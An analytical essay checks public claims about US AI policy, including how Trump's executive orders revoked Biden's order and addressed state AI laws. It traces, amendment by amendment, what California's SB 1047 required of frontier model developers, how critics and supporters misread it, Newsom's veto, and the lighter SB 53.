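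The fact sheet for this order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), nevertheless lists the revocation as something "today's executive order" does. Trump's order of December 2025 repeats the mistake in its purpose clause. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, got it right at the time, calling Biden's order "now-revoked" and the new one a review. For a quick check, readers can look at the notes to the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. The copy in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* cites Order 14148, section 2(ggg), for the revocation.

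The error was still appearing in June 2026, when a government contact added an entry to the tracker of national AI policies run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. An OECD analyst updated the entry the next day. The entry, *Executive Order 14179* (2026), dates the order's signing to 20 January, three days too early, and wrongly credits it with revoking Order 14110. Its worst error is to list the "immediate revocation" of Order 14110 "and all actions taken under it", when both of Trump's orders called for a review of those actions. It also says agencies must look for any rule that might hold back AI, but section 5 of the order covers only what they did under Biden's order.

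Revoking Order 14110 ended its instructions to agencies, so officials could drop the reports they had not yet written. Commerce had proposed rules on model reporting and on cloud customers but had finalised neither, so neither was binding. Work that agencies had finished stayed in place until somebody withdrew or replaced it. Two budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, M-24-10 and M-24-18, therefore remained in force after the revocation. Order 14179 gave the office 60 days to revise them, and it issued the replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, slightly late, in April 2025.

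The Defense Production Act is still there for a later president to use. The 10^26 figure also outlived the order, in California's SB 53.

### The order that "blocked" state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Mike Masnick collected headlines about it in *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (Techdirt, 2025), and accused the New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and the Guardian of telling readers that a president can override state law. Even Lawfare, a legal site, introduced Arroyo's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025) with a line about "blocking" the enactment and enforcement of state AI laws, though Arroyo's section-by-section summary is mostly accurate.

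No clause of the order cancels a state law. Sorting the verbs again gives this:

- Section 3: the Attorney General sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- Section 4: Commerce publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- Section 5: Commerce makes states on the list ineligible for some leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allows, and other agencies look at attaching similar conditions to grants.
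- Section 6: the head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) starts a proceeding on whether to adopt a disclosure standard that would preempt state laws.
- Section 7: the head of the Federal Trade Commission issues a policy statement. The heading begins with "Preemption", but a policy statement cannot by itself displace a state law.
- Section 8: two White House advisers draft a recommendation for Congress.

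Masnick was right about the headlines but too sweeping about the law. He described executive orders as memos to federal employees, which fits this order better than Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act. He also objected that the Justice Department can't challenge a law merely for conflicting with the president's policy. Section 3 uses the policy to choose which laws to challenge, but the grounds it lists are ordinary legal ones, such as interference with interstate commerce, and a challenge would succeed only if a court accepted them.

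Law firms described the order more accurately. Taft's *Executive Order 14365* told clients that the order does not overturn any state AI law, and ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised that those laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. But ZwillGen overstated one exception when it said that the order carves child safety out of "federal preemption efforts". The exceptions in section 8(b), for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, limit only what the advisers may propose to Congress. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from putting one on its list. The White House later promised not to target laws protecting children, but that promise is not in the order.

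The list was due on 11 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* reports that Commerce published it that day, and names the laws on it. But according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, written after 24 April, Commerce had still not released one. The delay held up more than section 4, because the broadband penalty depends on the list and the FCC's 90-day deadline starts only when Commerce publishes it.

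Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that in April the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against the one state law that the order mentions. The department argued that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, an argument it could have made without any order. Jenner & Block noticed that the department's press statement did not mention the task force, but thought the order could well have prompted the move. In June an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money. The finding about court action overlooks Colorado, unless the reporter meant only suits that the government starts itself.

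State legislators still introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before, according to an expert quoted in the same story. The administration sent Congress its framework. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would displace state laws for three years. In December, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) still treated a federal standard as only a possibility.

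The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt at preemption since the order. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The argument is stronger for presidents than for agencies, because a valid federal regulation can displace state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The effect of any FCC standard would therefore depend on the communications statutes, which Order 14365 cannot change.

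## Checking who is covered and what they risk: California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against mass casualties and similarly large harms. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill's page on LegiScan (2024), a legislation tracker, lists twelve versions, and some of the people arguing about the bill in public were reading different ones.

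The bill's main duties fell on the "developer" of a "covered model". In amending the bill, legislators changed both definitions and how sure a developer had to be that its model was safe.

| Version | Covered model | Fine-tuned copy of a covered model | Safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance, or "similar general capability" | Outside the main duties | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
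| 8 April | More than 10^26 operations, or performance matching a 2024 model of that size | Outside the main duties | As before |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Outside the main duties up to 25% of the original model's compute | "Reasonable assurance" |
| 20 June | As before, but a state agency may change the number of operations from 2027 | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | "Reasonable assurance" |
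| Final | As before | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, if costing over $10 million | "Reasonable care" |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A "hazardous capability" was the ability to help cause any of a few listed disasters, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. Until 20 June, a developer that met the safety standard could claim an exemption from most of the duties. A developer that could not claim it could still train and release its model if it followed a list of precautions.

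### A $2 million fine-tune

Suppose a startup downloads a covered model that anyone may use and modify, and spends $2 million on computing power to fine-tune it.

The California Legislature's text of 8 April defined any modified copy as a "derivative model". The duties to secure a model, test it and write a safety protocol applied only to a covered model "that is not a derivative model", so the startup had none of them. But the official digest described a duty on developers to report safety incidents, with no exception for derivatives, though the bill had one by June. The original developer also had to set "reasonable requirements" for people building on its model, and the startup would probably have found these in its licence.

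The answer under the April version would have been the same for a company spending $2 billion. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, Mowshowitz called this the bill's most serious flaw, because a company could turn a weak model into a powerful one and leave the original developer responsible. He suggested a limit of 25% of the original compute, or 10^26 operations if that was lower. The 5 June version had a 25% limit.

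Under the final text, the startup becomes a developer only if its fine-tuning uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. Its fine-tuning costs only $2 million, so it has no developer's duties. It would probably miss the compute threshold too, because at $100 million for 10^26 operations, $2 million buys 2 × 10^24, a fifteenth of the threshold.

The final text appears to contain a drafting error. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" includes copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the cost "exceeds" $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $2 million is neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. This makes no difference to the startup, but it could matter to the original developer, whose duty of care extends to derivatives. A court might well have corrected the error, since Section 7 called for the act to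 be liberally construed to serve its purposes.

The startup would still have had to follow ordinary negligence law, because SB 1047 did not change the Civil Code rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists that rule among existing laws.

### Did developers have to prove safety?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, wrote in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024) that SB 1047 would make developers "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, quoted the bill's requirement that developers affirm that a model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one.

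The quotation is accurate but omits the words just before it, which in the California Legislature's text of 5 June are "provide reasonable assurance that a covered model". In that version, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Developers had to make the declaration only if they wanted to claim the exemption. The group also complained that companies would have to certify a model before testing it. A developer could claim the exemption before training, but only for a model no more capable than one that was already exempt or clearly harmless.

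No version required proof, so the critics misread the bill, but they had a better case in spring than in summer. Until June the exemption had a demanding standard. A developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. Mowshowitz's article in May described this test as "reasonable assurance", a phrase the bill used at the time for the safety protocol, not the exemption. Ball had quoted the right words in February, in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, and fairly asked how anyone could exclude such a possibility before training. A model might, for example, write an innocent-looking email that a hacker then used against a water plant.

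The final bill required "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. A court would have looked at the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' protocols. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) suggests that the misreading helped to get the earlier standard removed, and that the change probably meant less rigour but more legal certainty.

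### Did an honest mistake mean prison?

Ball wrote in February that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony". The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, quoted its requirement to submit "a certification under penalty of perjury" and pointed out that perjury carries up to four years in prison. Supporters could cite the bill's clause on "good faith error", which kept a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in compliance if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

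The bill didn't define perjury, so the definition came from existing California law. Brookings quotes that standard, under which a defendant must have "willfully" stated that information was true while knowing it was false. The critics were wrong, because a developer who honestly makes a bad prediction has not done that.

Some supporters also argued that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges. Mowshowitz counted only a handful of cases in 2022. This argument is weaker, because an ambitious prosecutor could still single someone out. Ball later noted that a Senate committee had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's expenses. That is consistent with the bill's expansion of the crime of perjury, as described in the digest, but it doesn't mean that honest people would go to prison.

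After the August amendments, the bill no longer contained any criminal violations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024).

### Did the shutdown duty ban open models?

The bill required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of its model. Developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so a duty to shut down every copy would have made it illegal to release a covered model openly.

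In spring the definition covered all copies on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Mowshowitz took this to mean the developer's own computers, since the reference to custody would otherwise be pointless, but "a person" could be anyone. Scott Alexander supported the bill in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, but admitted in a footnote that the wording was "a little ambiguous". He relied on Wiener's office, which had told Asterisk, the magazine that published Mowshowitz's article, that it meant the narrower reading. A court would not have had to accept that assurance. On 5 June the legislature replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster.

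The next rewrite created a new problem. From 20 June, a full shutdown meant stopping:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the third item suggested that a developer could ignore copies outside its control, but the second item had no such limit. Brookings found this ambiguous, because "a covered model" seemed to include one that its developer had already released. Lawyers often treat a difference between neighbouring items as deliberate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) assured open-source developers that the duty covered only models a developer controlled, but its summary of the definition repeated the unlimited wording.

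The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li came out against the bill after the June change, arguing that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI. Her reading was therefore arguable at the time, but it was wrong for the final text, which changed the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

The final bill could still have discouraged open releases, and critics who objected to this had read it correctly. Brookings noted that people can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for under $2.50, so a jury might find that releasing a dangerous model openly showed a lack of reasonable care. Alexander accepted that companies might eventually be unable to release dangerous models openly and thought this sounded good.

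### Did it cover small firms?

In its first months, SB 1047 could have covered startups. Ball noticed in February that the bill's definition included any model that matched the performance of a very large one, however little it cost to train. A startup with an efficient method might have met that definition within a few years. Mowshowitz replied that a capable model needs safety checks whatever it cost, which defends the clause but concedes that it could cover cheaply trained models.

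The $100 million minimum ended this in June, at least for companies training their own models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, still claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings treats this as a misreading, but the claim was literally true of the June amendments, which set a minimum number of operations for fine-tuning and no minimum cost. That number, 3 × 10^25, was far more than most startups could run. The later $10 million minimum for fine-tuning made the claim false.

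As computing gets cheaper, fewer models reach the bill's $100 million threshold. Without the performance clause, the bill would also have missed dangerous models trained efficiently. The law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites the narrowed definition as an example of politics "defanging" regulation.

### What Ball got right about the agency

Early versions of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division inside California's technology department. A campaign group claimed that the Division would have "police powers". Mowshowitz correctly answered that the Attorney General would enforce the law. He then gave what he said was a full list of the Division's tasks, which included issuing guidance and processing certifications.

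This understated the Division's power. The spring text required developers without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance", which included the Division's own guidance. Mowshowitz mentioned this duty elsewhere in the same article but didn't connect it to the Division's power. The Division could also charge developers fees to cover its costs.

In *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, Ball quoted a clause that let the Division issue guidance on the "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for covered models. The bill didn't name any benchmarks, so this guidance would have greatly influenced who was covered. Ball concluded that the Division could widen its own jurisdiction. Within weeks, legislators amended the bill to explicitly let the Division change the compute thresholds by regulation.

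By then they had also added the $100 million minimum, which the agency could not change. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, argued that the agency could therefore exempt models from the law but not add any. A model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered, and he expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by 2027. Any model that cost more than $100 million would then already exceed 10^26 operations, so lowering the compute threshold would not cover any more models. Using the earlier figure of 28 million H100 hours, 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million once the hourly price falls below about $3.60, or somewhat lower for a real training run.

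Ball made mistakes in the same post. He listed "similar general capability" as one way a model could be covered, but that clause was no longer in the definition by 8 April. He also claimed that the Division could write the jury instructions for perjury cases. He quoted the factors that the Division had to consider, but not the preceding paragraph, which only let the Division propose instructions that the state's Judicial Council might adopt "at its discretion". The factors concerned the quality of a developer's precautions, which has little to do with whether somebody lied.

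Ball's broader objection, in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, was that even a well-written law of this kind would go wrong because of political and economic pressures on the regulator. Critics of Biden's order raised the same worry that mild rules would grow, and neither text could settle it.

The final version dropped the Division. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it gave enforcement to the Attorney General, created a nine-member board, and made the Government Operations Agency responsible for updating the thresholds. The agency's regulations and guidance needed the board's approval.

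### Mistakes by supporters

SB 1047 covered four categories of harm. The first included chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones, and the second included hacking the power grid. The third was a model committing some other crime on its own and doing $500 million of damage. The fourth was "other threats to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Astral Codex Ten listed the third category but left out the fourth, and later in the same post said the bill was "just about nukes and hacking the power grid".

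"A derivative model never counts," Mowshowitz wrote in May. This was true of the bill's main duties at the time, but in the final version a large enough fine-tune became a covered model with its own responsible developer. Mowshowitz had asked for something like this change, and his later guide describes it correctly. Anyone who relied on the May article in August, though, would have been misinformed.

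Brookings was less careful about enforcement than about the four disputed claims. It wrote that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. In the final text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the Attorney General could seek a court order for any violation. Civil penalties did require actual or imminent harm, but lesser harms such as property damage also counted. The penalties were up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

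An AI safety researcher who posted a favourable analysis of the spring text on the EA Forum handled the risk of error well. The researcher disclosed spending about four hours reading the bill, writing and editing, and warned that the post might therefore have missed things. The researcher later added a note that legislators had removed the exemption, which the researcher thought raised costs without improving safety.

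### Would courts stretch "other grave harms"?

The fourth category caused an argument in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Guide to SB 1047*. One commenter imagined Governor Newsom seeing a misleading picture made by Grok, xAI's chatbot, and telling the Attorney General to shut the model down. Another replied that the bill was very specific, naming weapons of mass destruction, $500 million in damage, or mass casualties. The first commenter pointed to the words "Other grave harms to public safety and security" and expected California's courts to interpret them in whatever way was politically convenient. A defender of the bill was confident that the courts would follow the text and offered to bet on it.

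Both sides quoted selectively. One side's list of specific harms left out the fourth category, and the sceptic's quotation stopped before the requirement that other harms be "of comparable severity" to those listed. Courts also usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind. The instruction to construe the act liberally does little to help the sceptic, because it referred to the act's purposes, and the findings were about threats such as weapons of mass destruction. It would be very hard to read the act as covering a misleading picture.

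When the two discussed terms for a bet, the sceptic proposed a different prediction, that the new board would issue guidance on subjects such as misinformation. The defender called this a much weaker claim, since guidance is not a court judgment. It was also more plausible. The final bill limited guidance to preventing critical harms, but it required developers to "consider" that guidance, and a cautious company might do more than consider it. The veto made it impossible to find out who was right.

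### The veto message

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) contains none of the four disputed claims. His main objection was that by "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", the bill might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. This is nearly the opposite of the claim about small firms. He also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that they applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

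Newsom read the definition correctly in his first objection. He wanted a law that could keep pace with the technology, but did not mention that the bill required yearly updates to the compute thresholds. Those updates could not remove the $100 million minimum, however, so the bill still would not have covered the small models that worried him. His remark about basic functions is partly fair. The duties did apply to a large model whatever its use, but they were meant to prevent critical harms, and a model that could not realistically cause one would have needed fewer safeguards.

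The misreadings may still have affected the outcome. Brookings believes some of them led to amendments, and a governor can feel political pressure without repeating the arguments behind it.

### SB 53

A year later Newsom signed SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as lighter than SB 1047, which critics had attacked for creating new liability, requiring shutdown capabilities, and making cloud companies check their customers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they largely decide what goes into it.

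SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded a late amendment exempting those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Readers can therefore tell from the bill's own text, without looking up the law of perjury, that it doesn't penalize honest and reasonable errors. Another late amendment cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

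The duty to follow a published framework creates less clear incentives. A company that must keep its promises has a reason to make vague ones, which would leave the public with less information than a voluntary policy might. But publication also lets customers, journalists and rival companies compare the frameworks, and a conspicuously empty one could embarrass the company that wrote it. The maximum penalty is $1 million, so the largest developers may care more about embarrassment than about the fine.
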